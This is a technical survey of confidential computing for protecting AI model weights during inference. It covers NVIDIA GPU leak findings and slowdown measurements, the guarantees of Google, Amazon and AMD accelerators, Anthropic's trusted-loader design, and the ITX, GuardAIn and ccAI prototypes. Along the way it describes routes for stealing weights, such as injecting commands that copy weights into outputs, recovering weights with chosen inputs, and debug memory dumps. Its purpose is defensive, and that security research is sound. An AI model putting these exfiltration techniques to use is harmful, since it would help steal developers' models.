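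Other paths leaked less. The duration of some memory transfers showed whether they were large (4,096 bytes) or small (256 bytes or fewer). When the driver wipes GPU memory, a security processor verifies the signature on each command but cannot encrypt its reply, so an attacker could tamper with the signal that the wipe is complete. The paper does not demonstrate an attack that uses any of these weaknesses to steal data.

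None of the demonstrated leaks exposed model weights. However, weights travel to the GPU through CUDA, and this was the only path whose security the researchers marked as unknown. They saw CUDA obtain session keys and use the encryption library, but could only infer which data it encrypted.

Asad and Grunseid have since supplied part of the missing evidence, using a B200. They copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the host and counted the decryption calls, which covered 8.44 gibibytes, so large copies in that direction are encrypted. The evidence is less direct for copies to the GPU, which is the direction weights move. Those copies have almost the same speed limit, as they would if software were encrypting them too.

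Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data as well. They mention no response from NVIDIA. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for wiping memory, but do not say whether the change is related to their disclosure.

### How much speed is lost

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Chrapek and colleagues tested an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested an H200. Asad and Grunseid, of the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, made the most detailed measurements by switching the mode on and off on one server with eight B200s. NVIDIA published its own results for a B300 server.

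In the table below, throughput is the number of tokens per second that a server produces for all its users together.

| Source | GPUs | Model and serving software | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | batches of 1 to 64; 128 tokens in, 128 out | about 39%, falling to 26% (converted, see below) |
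| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), modified SGLang | 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | the same | the same | 1.5% |
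| NVIDIA (vendor's figures) | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once; 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% |

Schambach and colleagues report a throughput "overhead" on the H200 that falls from 62.8% to 35.0% as batches grow, but these figures need a correction. If the server had lost 62.8% of its throughput, the time between tokens should have risen by about 169%, but they report a rise of at most 73.9%. The figures are consistent if the ordinary server had 62.8% higher throughput than the confidential one, which is a loss of about 39%. The loss at the largest batch size is then about 26%.

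NVIDIA's summary is also more favourable than its data. The company advertises performance of "up to 98%" of the ordinary mode, but its table includes a case at 92.5%. The table gives no figures for the time until a user sees the first token, although NVIDIA lists it among its metrics. That delay can grow more than one would expect from the throughput figures. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests with standard software, it rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

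### Why small pieces of work lose most

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, and the host has to send a command to launch each one. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch in the ordinary mode and 15.7 in the confidential mode, where the command travels over an encrypted channel. This adds about 12 microseconds to each launch, regardless of how much work the kernel does.

They checked this explanation on Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at a time. The serving software, vLLM, made about 185 launches for each step, in which the model produces one token per request. At 12 microseconds each, the launches should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. This made each step about 50% longer and reduced the server's throughput by a third.

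Larger batches spread this delay over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid estimate that the same 2.28 milliseconds would lengthen a step by about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service. Chrapek et al. and Schambach et al. also found that the performance loss tends to shrink as batches and prompts grow.

Another remedy is to send fewer commands. CUDA graphs record a sequence of kernels so that the host can launch them all with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 kernels per step, the confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the host launched every kernel separately, and 1.04 times as long when it launched them as a single graph.

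Much of the remaining loss on a single GPU comes from how serving software is written. SGLang normally copies finished tokens back to the host while the GPU starts its next step. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for that copy, so the GPU sits idle, which cut Qwen3-8B's throughput by up to 39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate worker thread and made a few smaller changes. With the modified software, a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, ran within 1% of its ordinary speed in most tests, although it still lost 6.5% with one combination of long prompts and long answers.

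This probably explains some of the disagreement between the studies. The H200 test used a small model with short prompts and answers on older software, and fixed delays matter most under those conditions. But fixed delays do not explain why Chrapek and colleagues lost so little performance with a model of similar size, and the tests differ in too many other ways to identify the reason.

When a model runs on several GPUs, NVLink encryption slows communication between them in a way that better software can't fix. Asad and Grunseid found that direct copies between B200s were 11 to 18% slower, and that a very small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The effect depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share the work of each layer and have to combine their results for every layer. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 roughly halved the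 loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

The loss also shrinks as answers get longer, because the GPUs exchange a great deal of data while processing the prompt but little for each new token. With eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. These were single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. A service that reads long documents and returns short summaries should expect a loss closer to 14.4% if it relies on tensor parallelism.

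### Moving weights to the GPU

Transfers from the host slow down far more than calculations do. On a B200, large encrypted copies ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, and one test recorded 3.5, compared with 51.6 in the ordinary mode. The main bottleneck is on the host, where a single processor core encrypts the data for each GPU. Using more cores for the same GPU did not help, and using 16 threads nearly halved the speed of copying to the GPU. NVIDIA recommends a newer version of the encryption library OpenSSL, which makes better use of recent processors.

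For most services, the slow encrypted link delays start-up. Sending 100 gigabytes of weights to one GPU takes about 10 seconds with encryption and 2 seconds without. The weights then stay in the GPU's memory. The slow link becomes a serious problem if the model does not fit in that memory and the server has to keep fetching some of the weights from host memory. Asad and Grunseid advise against fetching weights this way in the confidential mode.

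Attestation adds little to start-up time. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting an Intel virtual machine and an H200 together took 1.16 seconds on average. Their verifier ran on the same host and skipped some checks because the hardware was pre-production and software support was incomplete, so a real service would probably take somewhat longer.

A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B in an Intel TEE on the host processor and found that, for small batches, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token at cloud prices. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. Intel supported the study and provided hardware. Larger models still need GPUs. Llama 2 70B needed two processors and missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token.

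When a model needs more than one GPU server, the confidential mode slows data transfer between servers. It blocks direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, so data has to pass through each host on the way. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. Neither Asad and Grunseid's measurements nor NVIDIA's published figures cover serving across several servers.

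## What do Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators guarantee?

NVIDIA designed its confidential mode to work even if an attacker controls the host. Google's published design for its TPUs relies instead on keeping attackers off the host, and Google itself checks that the host is sound. Relying on Google's check matters little to people who use Google's own AI products, but it matters a lot to another company that runs its model on Google's chips.

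### Google's Private AI Compute

In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a system that runs its Gemini models on private data from users' phones. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, says that the Recorder app on Pixel phones, for example, uses it to summarise transcripts. He promises that nobody except the user can access the data, "not even Google". Google has no reason to hide its own weights from itself, but the published documents explain how it protects a TPU server.

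A request from a phone first passes through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Google. A front-end server then passes the request to an orchestration server, which chooses a TPU machine to run the model. Another server filters the answer before it returns to the phone. All of these servers except the TPU machine run on ordinary processors, inside confidential virtual machines that use AMD's SEV-SNP.

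The model runs on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the platform's privacy and security as "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can open a shell (a command line) on the machine, even in an emergency. The machine runs only software that Google has approved and attested. It encrypts its traffic with other servers after each side has checked the other's credentials.

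These checks start with Titan, a security chip that Google designed. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains that Titan sits between the processors and the flash memory that holds their firmware. Titan blocks firmware that Google has not signed or has since revoked, and it reports measurements to Google's control plane, the systems that manage the company's machines. The control plane keeps a server out of production if its measurements do not match the expected values.

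Google also uses a root of trust called Caliptra, which sits inside the package of a processor, GPU or TPU. It measures the chip's firmware and signs the result with its own protected key. An attacker with physical access could tamper with the slow connection between Titan and a processor, but would find it much harder to reach Caliptra inside the package.

According to the brief, Google first extended this architecture to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation. Google (2025) lists an "integrated root-of-trust" in conference slides on Ironwood, the seventh generation, but doesn't explain how it works. So recent TPUs can probably sign statements about their own firmware, but in every case Google describes, the statement goes to Google.

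### How Google's servers prove themselves to each other

In the exchange described earlier, a key server checks the hardware's report itself. Google's servers leave this to Borg Prime, the central scheduler for every task on Google's internal network. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security consultancy NCC Group, describe the process:

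1. A server starts in its protected environment and generates a pair of keys.
2. It sends Borg Prime an attestation report that contains the public key.
3. Borg Prime checks the report. If it is satisfied, it signs a token stating that the key belongs to a genuine server with the expected software. The token is valid for a limited time.
4. Other servers check the token before they open an encrypted connection. They do not check the report.

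The phone relies on another intermediary, Google's key service, Keystore. The phone's software contains a public key for the front-end server, and Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts messages for a front-end server only if the server presents a valid token from Borg Prime. The phone can therefore check that Google's systems accepted the server, but it doesn't receive the evidence they used.

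If a model owner's key server had to rely on these tokens, it could verify that Google had approved a TPU machine, but not that the hardware had reported the right software.

### Is the hardened TPU platform a TEE?

A month before Google's announcement, a Google representative said that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. elsiejang1 heard this at a workshop of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The representative also said that more demand might put the feature on Google's roadmap. Google had wanted it since at least May 2024, when the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level.

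The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of protection. Confidential computing is meant to protect secrets even if an administrator has replaced the hypervisor. On the hardened TPU platform, Google tries to ensure that no administrator can replace the hypervisor or log in at all. If either method works, an administrator can't read the secrets.

If an attacker exploits a flaw in the host's operating system and gains full control of it, they still face the GPU's firewall and an encrypted link on a server with a confidential GPU. Google has not explained what hardware barrier, if any, would still protect the weights on a TPU server.

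In the brief, Google attributes memory encryption and an IOMMU, a circuit that restricts which memory a device can access, to Private AI Compute as a whole. It does not say whether the encryption covers the TPU's memory, and elsiejang1 found no public documentation of hardware memory encryption on the chip. The diagram labels the TPU machines only with Titan and the other servers with AMD's technology. Most of the text supports that division, although one sentence could mean that AMD's TEE protects the TPU workloads too.

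Google has published even less about the links between TPUs. Up to 9,216 Ironwood chips can work as one group, so those links can carry a lot of sensitive data. In its Titanium document, Google Cloud says only that "some machine-learning infrastructure" uses proprietary protection for data in transit.

### What a cloud customer can check

Private AI Compute serves Google's own products. Other companies rent TPUs through Google Cloud, where they get less evidence about the machine. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, listed Trillium and Ironwood as generally available in November 2026. That month Google announced TPU 8tx, a system for confidential inference. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), Mark Lohmeyer of Google Cloud says TPU 8tx brings hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time", so the TPUs that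 customers can already rent lack it.

Model owners on Google Cloud can check an NVIDIA GPU more thoroughly than Google's own accelerators. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, and quotes a customer who chose them because both the processor and the GPU provide hardware-signed attestation.

TPU 8tx may change this, but the product page still lists it as "coming soon". TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, a training chip, but with an AMD host processor instead of Google's Arm-based Axion. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* notes that Google's list of confidential virtual machines includes AMD and Intel processors but no Arm ones. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose AMD because its audited confidential software runs only on x86, the processor family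 that Intel and AMD make.

Since the silicon is the same, the new protection must come from features already in the 8t, from the AMD host, or from both. Tom's Hardware reports that the isolation is meant to cover model weights as well as users' data, but that Google has not released attestation details. A model owner can't yet tell whether the TPU signs its own report or whether a key server outside Google could check it. Without a signed report that can be checked outside Google, the customer would still have to trust Google about the state of the chip.

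### What NCC Group examined

Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute in 2025, before launch. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it:

| Person-days | Work |
|---|---|
| 21 | architecture of the whole system, including the TPU platform |
| 20 | cryptography and attestation between the phone, the front end and the internal servers |
| 44 | the front end's source code, the relay, the log of approved software and the limits on outgoing connections |
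| 15 | the public report |

The review covered the TPU platform's architecture, but Anderson and colleagues describe no test of its hardware or firmware. They excluded AMD's confidential computing platform, the phone apps and the implementation of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between the servers. For ALTS, they checked only whether Google used it correctly. The review is good evidence about the design but weak evidence on whether an attacker who controlled the host could read a TPU's memory.

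It produced 11 findings, none of which concerned theft of weights. The reviewers rated three medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker make a program unavailable by exhausting its memory. The third would let an attacker link a user to a request by comparing message times. Google said it was fixing the memory problems, and called the timing attack theoretical because traffic from many users would hide any one user's.

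For protecting weights, the gaps in the evidence matter more than the findings, as the rule against shell access shows. Google allows broader administrative permissions on machines under repair than on machines in service. It says that the repair state requires a fresh installation and that a start-up check prevents anyone from using that state to tamper with the service. The reviewers found the permissions appropriate but did not examine how Google enforces them.

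Outgoing connections are another weakness. The front-end, orchestration and model-serving programs depended on more than 370 other Google services. The reviewers checked the list of these services only lightly, looking for any that might receive private data. The list limits accidental leaks, but Google's team acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore it. If an attacker got a modified serving program approved, the list would not stop it from sending the weights elsewhere.

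At the time of the review, outsiders could not confirm which software the machines ran. Google publishes hashes of the programs before they handle traffic, but an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check a machine against them. It was also unclear whether the log covered every configuration file that affects security. Trail of Bits found that kind of gap in WhatsApp's system.

Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. The 2025 version of Private AI Compute deleted a user's data when the session ended, but Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a memory that persists across a user's devices. NCC Group's 2025 review doesn't cover this addition. Google's description of the TPU platform has changed less. Tom's Hardware quotes a September brief that calls it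 "comparable to a typical TEE".

### If Google itself is the attacker

The reviewers concluded that the system gives strong protection against a malicious insider. No single administrator should be able to obtain user data, even with full control of the hypervisors on many servers. But they added the exception "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to a modified front-end server that sends a copy of every request to another system.

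Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable. The TPU must compute on unencrypted data, so the company that designs it could always build in a hidden way to leak that data. Splitting each calculation among several independent companies, so that none sees the data, would prevent this but is as impractical as homomorphic encryption.

Users must therefore trust whoever designs the chip, but it doesn't follow that the same company must also decide which software is genuine. To hide a leak in a TPU, Google would have to alter the design and manufacture new chips, whereas it could produce a false token by changing only Borg Prime. If an independent organisation checked the attestation reports, Google could still build a malicious chip, but it couldn't approve malicious software on its own.

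Apple has tried this kind of separation inside Google's data centres. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) describes the version on Google Cloud, which combines NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chip. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every machine in the service. Components that an attacker could exploit to extract user data need at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

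Apple released this version as a preview in summer 2026 and planned to add its full protections gradually, so it is too early to judge how well the design works. It also uses NVIDIA GPUs, not TPUs. Still, it suggests that a tenant can take part of the decision away from Google if the accelerator provides evidence the tenant can check.

### Which guarantees carry over to weights

If Google ran another developer's model on the hardened TPU platform, the ban on shell access and the restriction to approved software would protect the weights from a single administrator, just as they protect prompts. The encrypted connections would also protect weights travelling between servers.

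Other safeguards in Google's 2025 system would do little to protect the weights. Google designed the system to delete each user's data after the session so that a later intruder would not find it, but the weights have to stay in memory as long as the model is in service. The relay makes it difficult to pick out one user's requests, but a thief could take the weights from any server that holds a complete copy of the model.

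Google's control of the whole system is also a bigger problem for a developer than for most users. A Gemini user has already chosen to let Google's model process their data, whereas a developer such as Anthropic would be trusting a competitor with its most valuable asset. Google has strong commercial and legal reasons not to steal a customer's weights, and large customers may negotiate better protection than the public documents describe. But the public design gives an outside developer no technical way to prevent or detect theft by Google.

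### Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon has two families of AI chips, Trainium and the older Inferentia. Both run in Amazon's data centres on servers that use the Nitro System, the company's hardware and software for isolating virtual machines. In a survey written around the start of 2026, elsiejang1 describes this isolation as strong.

Nitro's attestation is more useful to an outside model owner than Google's internal checks, because the owner can check the report on its own key server. But the report concerns the host, and Nitro Enclaves have historically worked only on the host's processor. To use decrypted weights on Trainium, a program has to send them out of the enclave, and the report doesn't establish the state of the chip that receives them. Unless the chip adds protection of its own, this setup has a TEE only on the host. elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption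 on Trainium or Inferentia comparable to NVIDIA's confidential mode.

Her survey does not establish whether Trainium chips sign reports about their own firmware. If they don't, a key server cannot distinguish a chip with current firmware from one with altered firmware, and has to rely on Amazon to keep altered chips out of service. Even if they do, Amazon designs the accelerator, builds the Nitro System, operates the servers and issues the host's attestation, so a model owner can move the key server out of Amazon's control, but the server will still base its decision on evidence that Amazon controls.

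### AMD's Instinct

Unlike Google and Amazon, AMD sells its Instinct GPUs to other companies to install and operate, so the company that designs the chip may not be the one that runs the server. AMD also makes processors with SEV-SNP, and an extension called SEV-TIO can bring a GPU inside the trust boundary of a confidential virtual machine. SEV-TIO relies on TDISP, the standard that is also due to replace NVIDIA's staging buffer.

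elsiejang1 concludes that this is weaker than NVIDIA's design because an Instinct GPU has no TEE of its own. She equates it with the fallback that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which a TEE on the host feeds an ordinary accelerator. That comparison seems a little harsh. In the fallback the link is unencrypted, whereas SEV-TIO encrypts it, and a GPU that uses TDISP must be able to give some evidence of its identity.

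Her main concern still holds. An encrypted link protects the weights only until they reach the GPU. After that, their secrecy depends on whether the GPU blocks every other route to its memory, such as debugging tools or the operator's firmware-update interface. NVIDIA's GPUs have a firewall for this purpose, and outside researchers have tested it. elsiejang1 gives no evidence of an equivalent for Instinct. She also doesn't specify which Instinct models and servers support SEV-TIO, so a buyer would have to confirm support for the exact combination of processor, GPU, firmware and driver.

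### The platforms compared

elsiejang1 has no notes on Microsoft's Maia accelerator or the chip that Broadcom is designing for OpenAI, so the table leaves them out. "Not documented" means that Google's descriptions of its TPUs do not answer the question. "Unknown" means that elsiejang1's survey does not settle it.

| Platform | Memory encryption on the accelerator | Link to the host | Links between accelerators | Report signed by the device | Who can verify it | Who must be trusted |
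|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Hopper: no; B200: sources conflict; both closed to the host | encrypted | Hopper: unencrypted; Blackwell: encrypted | yes | the customer, using NVIDIA's certificates and reference values | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD for the host processor |
| Google TPU (Trillium, Ironwood) | not documented | not documented | proprietary protection on some systems; details not documented | probably, but sent to Google | Google; for Private AI Compute, also auditors it admits | Google |
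| Google TPU 8tx (announced) | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | at least Google and AMD |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | no public documentation found by elsiejang1 | unknown | unknown | unknown; AWS attests the host's software | the customer, for the host's software | Amazon |
| AMD Instinct with SEV-TIO | unknown | encrypted | unknown | implied by TDISP; details unknown | the owner of the virtual machine, in principle | AMD, for both processor and GPU |

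## How can weights be protected on a chip without its own trusted execution environment?

A developer that rents Amazon's Trainium or Google Cloud's current TPUs has no public assurance that the chip can stop the host from accessing its memory. Unless the manufacturer changes the chip, the protection has to come from outside it.

### Two ways to bridge

When only the host has a TEE, the designer can extend it to include the accelerator, an approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging. The designer then has to make sure nothing else on the machine can access the accelerator.

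One way is to enforce access rules in hardware. The server could reserve some processor cores for the TEE and let only those cores run code that uses the accelerator. It could also set aside a region of the accelerator's memory that the host can write to but only the accelerator can read. The TEE would put the weights there, so an attacker who took over the host's operating system could not read them back. A matching region in the TEE would receive the outputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give these as examples of useful features but do not describe a particular server that has them.

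The other way is to treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE. If the accelerator belongs to that virtual machine, it is inside the protected boundary by definition and needs no special rules. But the boundary also contains an operating system and all its services, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A TEE that runs a single program has less code for an attacker to exploit.

Both methods send the weights to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone who attaches a probe to the PCIe link can copy them. With a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor may be able to copy them too, because data for the accelerator has to pass through ordinary host memory, as it does with NVIDIA's GPUs. The hypervisor can read that memory, and the weights must be unencrypted there if the accelerator cannot decrypt them.

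An attacker may also be able to read weights from the accelerator itself, either by dumping its memory with engineers' debugging tools or by loading a second program that reads the first program's data. Software in the TEE has to block both routes before any weights reach the accelerator. If the chip provides no way to block them, bridging cannot protect the weights from these attacks.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

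Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025), a post that accompanied the joint paper, describes a system the company was building along these lines. Anthropic said it was exploring this design because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing.

The design splits the inference server in two. A small program called the trusted loader runs in its own virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights and operates the accelerator. Most of the serving software runs outside that virtual machine, on what Anthropic calls the untrusted side. It sends programs and encrypted data to the loader, much as it would send work to a chip, and receives encrypted results. Anthropic therefore calls the loader a "virtual accelerator".

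The loader does not depend on the model's architecture, so a new model with different layers can use the same loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loader might rarely need to change. Engineers can change the untrusted software as often as they like without putting the weights at risk, as long as the loader works correctly. The loader's image must not contain any secrets, because an attacker could extract them.

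Suppose a customer asks Claude to translate a sentence. The loader has already passed the key server's check, received the key and put the weights on the accelerator. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The request reaches Anthropic's servers already encrypted.
2. The API server, which handles customers' requests, decrypts it and turns the text into tokens. It encrypts the tokens and sends them on.
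3. The untrusted part of the inference server receives the encrypted tokens and asks the loader to run the model on them.
4. The loader decrypts the tokens and runs an approved program on the accelerator.
5. The loader encrypts the translation and returns it. The translation travels back to the customer through the API server.

The prompt is therefore unencrypted on the API server, in the loader and in the accelerator. The weights never go to the API server, and the loader never releases them.

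### Why the loader accepts only signed programs

An intruder on the untrusted side cannot read the weights directly, but could try to make the loader send them out. For example, the intruder might submit a program that copies weights into the answer. The loader would encrypt that answer like any other, and an accomplice posing as an ordinary customer would receive it.

To prevent this, the loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server. The build server is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

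Signatures may not be sufficient, because an attacker can also misuse an approved program. In the earlier example, the approved program multiplies each of the weights 2 and 3 by an input and adds the results. An attacker who can choose the inputs to this layer and read the sum can learn both weights, because the inputs 1 and 0 give 2, and the inputs 0 and 1 give 3. Repeating this would recover the whole layer.

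The loader therefore also has to control how the untrusted software uses each program. For instance, it could run only complete passes through the model and withhold every intermediate result. Encrypting the results helps, since an intruder who controls only the inference server cannot read them. Anthropic's post doesn't explain what other limits the loader would place on inputs and outputs.

Anthropic suggested that the loader might later enforce further rules, such as a limit on outgoing traffic. It might also process only requests signed by a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses.

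### What the loader does not protect against

The joint paper puts the loader inside a TEE. Anthropic expected to use widely available TPM technology to provide attestation and switch off debugging tools. Encrypted memory was a problem because the features for sharing it with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre.

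This is a large concession because, although the hypervisor isolates the loader's virtual machine from the rest of the inference server, no hardware isolates it from the hypervisor. The virtual machine is therefore not a TEE by the usual definition. A corrupt administrator at the provider could find the weights in a snapshot of the virtual machine's memory. Cloud providers also commonly implement a virtual machine's TPM in software, in which case an attacker who controlled the provider's systems might be able to falsify the attestation too.

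The loader is still useful against a less powerful attacker. The untrusted software is large and changes often, so it is likely to contain flaws. An intruder who exploits one would normally find the weights in the same machine's memory. With the loader, the intruder also has to break out of the virtual machine or find a flaw in the loader to reach the weights.

That second flaw could be in the code that reads incoming data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in handling model files, prompts or network messages could let an attacker run code inside the protected environment. They recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

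Anthropic called its post a sketch of early research and said it was too soon to predict what the company would eventually offer. The post is evidence of Anthropic's plans in June 2025, but it doesn't establish how the company protects Claude's weights today. Anthropic also asked chip designers to build confidential computing into their accelerators, because a root of trust on the chip would greatly reduce how much of such a system has to be trusted.

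### Adding protection to the chip: ITX

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to add a TEE to an AI accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) made by the chip company Graphcore. A team mainly from Microsoft worked with Graphcore on the additions, which they called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX).

The host does not need a TEE of its own because the code and data it passes to the IPU are encrypted. New circuits in the IPU decrypt them at the full speed of the PCIe link. A separate security chip on the same board holds a secret unique to the device, signs attestation reports, and starts and stops the TEE.

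The IPU's structure makes it easier to protect than a GPU. Its memory is on the chip, beside 1,472 small processor cores, so data can move between memory and cores without leaving the chip. The compiler also fixes the order of calculations and data transfers in advance, so a hostile host cannot add a command while the program runs, whereas on a GPU the host's software directs the work throughout.

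The design is harder to use for today's large models because each IPU has only about 900 megabytes of memory. A model with 397 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill more than 440 chips. An operator could spread the model over that many chips or keep fetching encrypted weights from the host. Spreading it would require encrypted links between the chips, which the prototype lacked.

Vaswani and colleagues built ITX into a chip made in 2020 and tested it on a development board. The additions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5%. Training was up to 17 times as fast as in a TEE on an AMD processor. They did not present it as a finished product. An attacker with physical access could still tap the links between IPUs or the connection to the security chip. The team proposed encrypting the links and moving the security functions onto the IPU in a later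 generation.

### Changing only the firmware: Ascend-CC and GuardAIn

A chip may already contain enough hardware for a TEE. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich, tested this idea on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU). *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues) is the same group's fuller account. Both papers use the same chip and report the same main results for inference, so they count as one piece of evidence.

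The Ascend 910A has a secret key in its fuses and several general-purpose processor cores that can decrypt data. It also has a unit that controls which parts of its memory the host can reach. The researchers changed the firmware to use these components as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and prompt into the NPU's memory and tells the NPU to run the model.
2. The NPU removes the host's access to that memory.
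3. The NPU checks that the host has not changed the planned operations or their order.
4. The NPU's processor cores decrypt the weights and the prompt.
5. The NPU runs the model, encrypts the answer and lets the host read it.

The firmware waits for confirmation that the host can no longer access the memory before the NPU decrypts the weights. Otherwise, the host could copy them. The firmware also refuses to write the answer to memory that is already in use, because the host could specify the weights' location as the destination for the answer and cause the NPU to send the weights out.

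The check on the operations, like Anthropic's signed programs, guards against commands that would leak the weights. The model owner computes a code for the approved sequence of operations, using a key shared only with the NPU. If the host inserts a command that copies weights into the answer, the code no longer matches the sequence and the NPU stops. The host can still see how the model's layers are arranged, because Huawei's software needs this information to prepare the work.

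Dhar and colleagues measured slowdowns of generally less than 0.1% on versions of Llama with 7 to 13 billion weights. On a much smaller model, with 125 million weights, the slowdown was 16% for a 50-token prompt and 0.91% for a 2,000-token prompt. Loading that model took 50 to 71% longer, but this added only about 0.17 seconds. All the inference tests ran one request at a time, so they do not measure the slowdown on a busy service.

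GuardAIn's larger limitation is that it works on only one NPU at a time. An Ascend 910A's 32 gigabytes of memory were not enough to run even Llama 2 13B with prompts longer than about 2,000 tokens. If a model were spread over several NPUs, each would have to encrypt the data it sends to the others. The links between Ascend 910A chips can carry 60 gigabytes per second, but the cores that handle encryption reached at most 6.1. Dhar and colleagues concede that encrypting this traffic would need dedicated hardware, so a version for frontier models could not rely on firmware alone.

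GuardAIn also allows only one user per NPU, because a malicious model owner could otherwise copy one user's data into another's answer. Commercial services, however, usually process many users' requests together. A company that decrypts prompts on its own API server could perhaps act as the single user, but its customers would then have to trust it with their prompts.

Dhar and colleagues think the approach could extend to GPUs and TPUs. Huawei's researchers changed the firmware for a Huawei chip, but a developer that rents TPUs would need Google to change theirs because of secure boot.

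### A controller between the host and the chip: ccAI

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the accelerator and its firmware unchanged and places a security controller just before the accelerator, on its PCIe connection to the host. The design relies on many different accelerators using PCIe, which divides data into packets with a standard format.

A confidential virtual machine on the host runs the accelerator's usual driver. A program added to that virtual machine encrypts the weights before they leave it, and the controller decrypts them just before they reach the accelerator. Someone who controls the hypervisor or taps the server's main PCIe connection sees only encrypted weights. This largely solves bridging's problem of an unencrypted link.

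The controller examines the header of every packet and treats it in one of four ways:

| Packet | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| from an unauthorised sender | blocks it |
| contains weights, prompts or answers | encrypts or decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it |
| contains commands or other non-secret data that affects the calculation | checks that nobody has altered it |
| contains routine signals, such as interrupts | lets it through |

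When a job ends, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory.

The weights are still unencrypted on the short connection between the controller and the accelerator. Wang and colleagues propose sealing both in a case with pressure and temperature sensors. The attestation report would include the sensors' readings so a remote user could detect tampering. They don't mention such a case when describing their prototype. They also assume that the accelerator's own firmware is free of malicious code.

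The team built the controller on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The controller worked with three NVIDIA GPUs, including an A100, and with accelerators from Tenstorrent and Enflame. This is the best evidence so far that one hardware design can protect different makes of accelerator.

Wang and colleagues report overheads of 0.05 to 5.67%, although their chart shows one case in which the first token took 6.13% longer. On the A100, the delay rose from about 0.5% with one request to more than 5% with 24 or more requests at once. Busy services use large batches, so 5% is probably the better estimate for them. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, by contrast, performance losses tend to shrink as batches grow.

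The ccAI prototype handles one accelerator per controller, but frontier models need many accelerators working together. Data that travels over separate links such as NVLink never passes through the PCIe controller, so ccAI cannot encrypt it. The prototype ran models with 70 and 83 billion weights, but only with each weight rounded to four or two bits.

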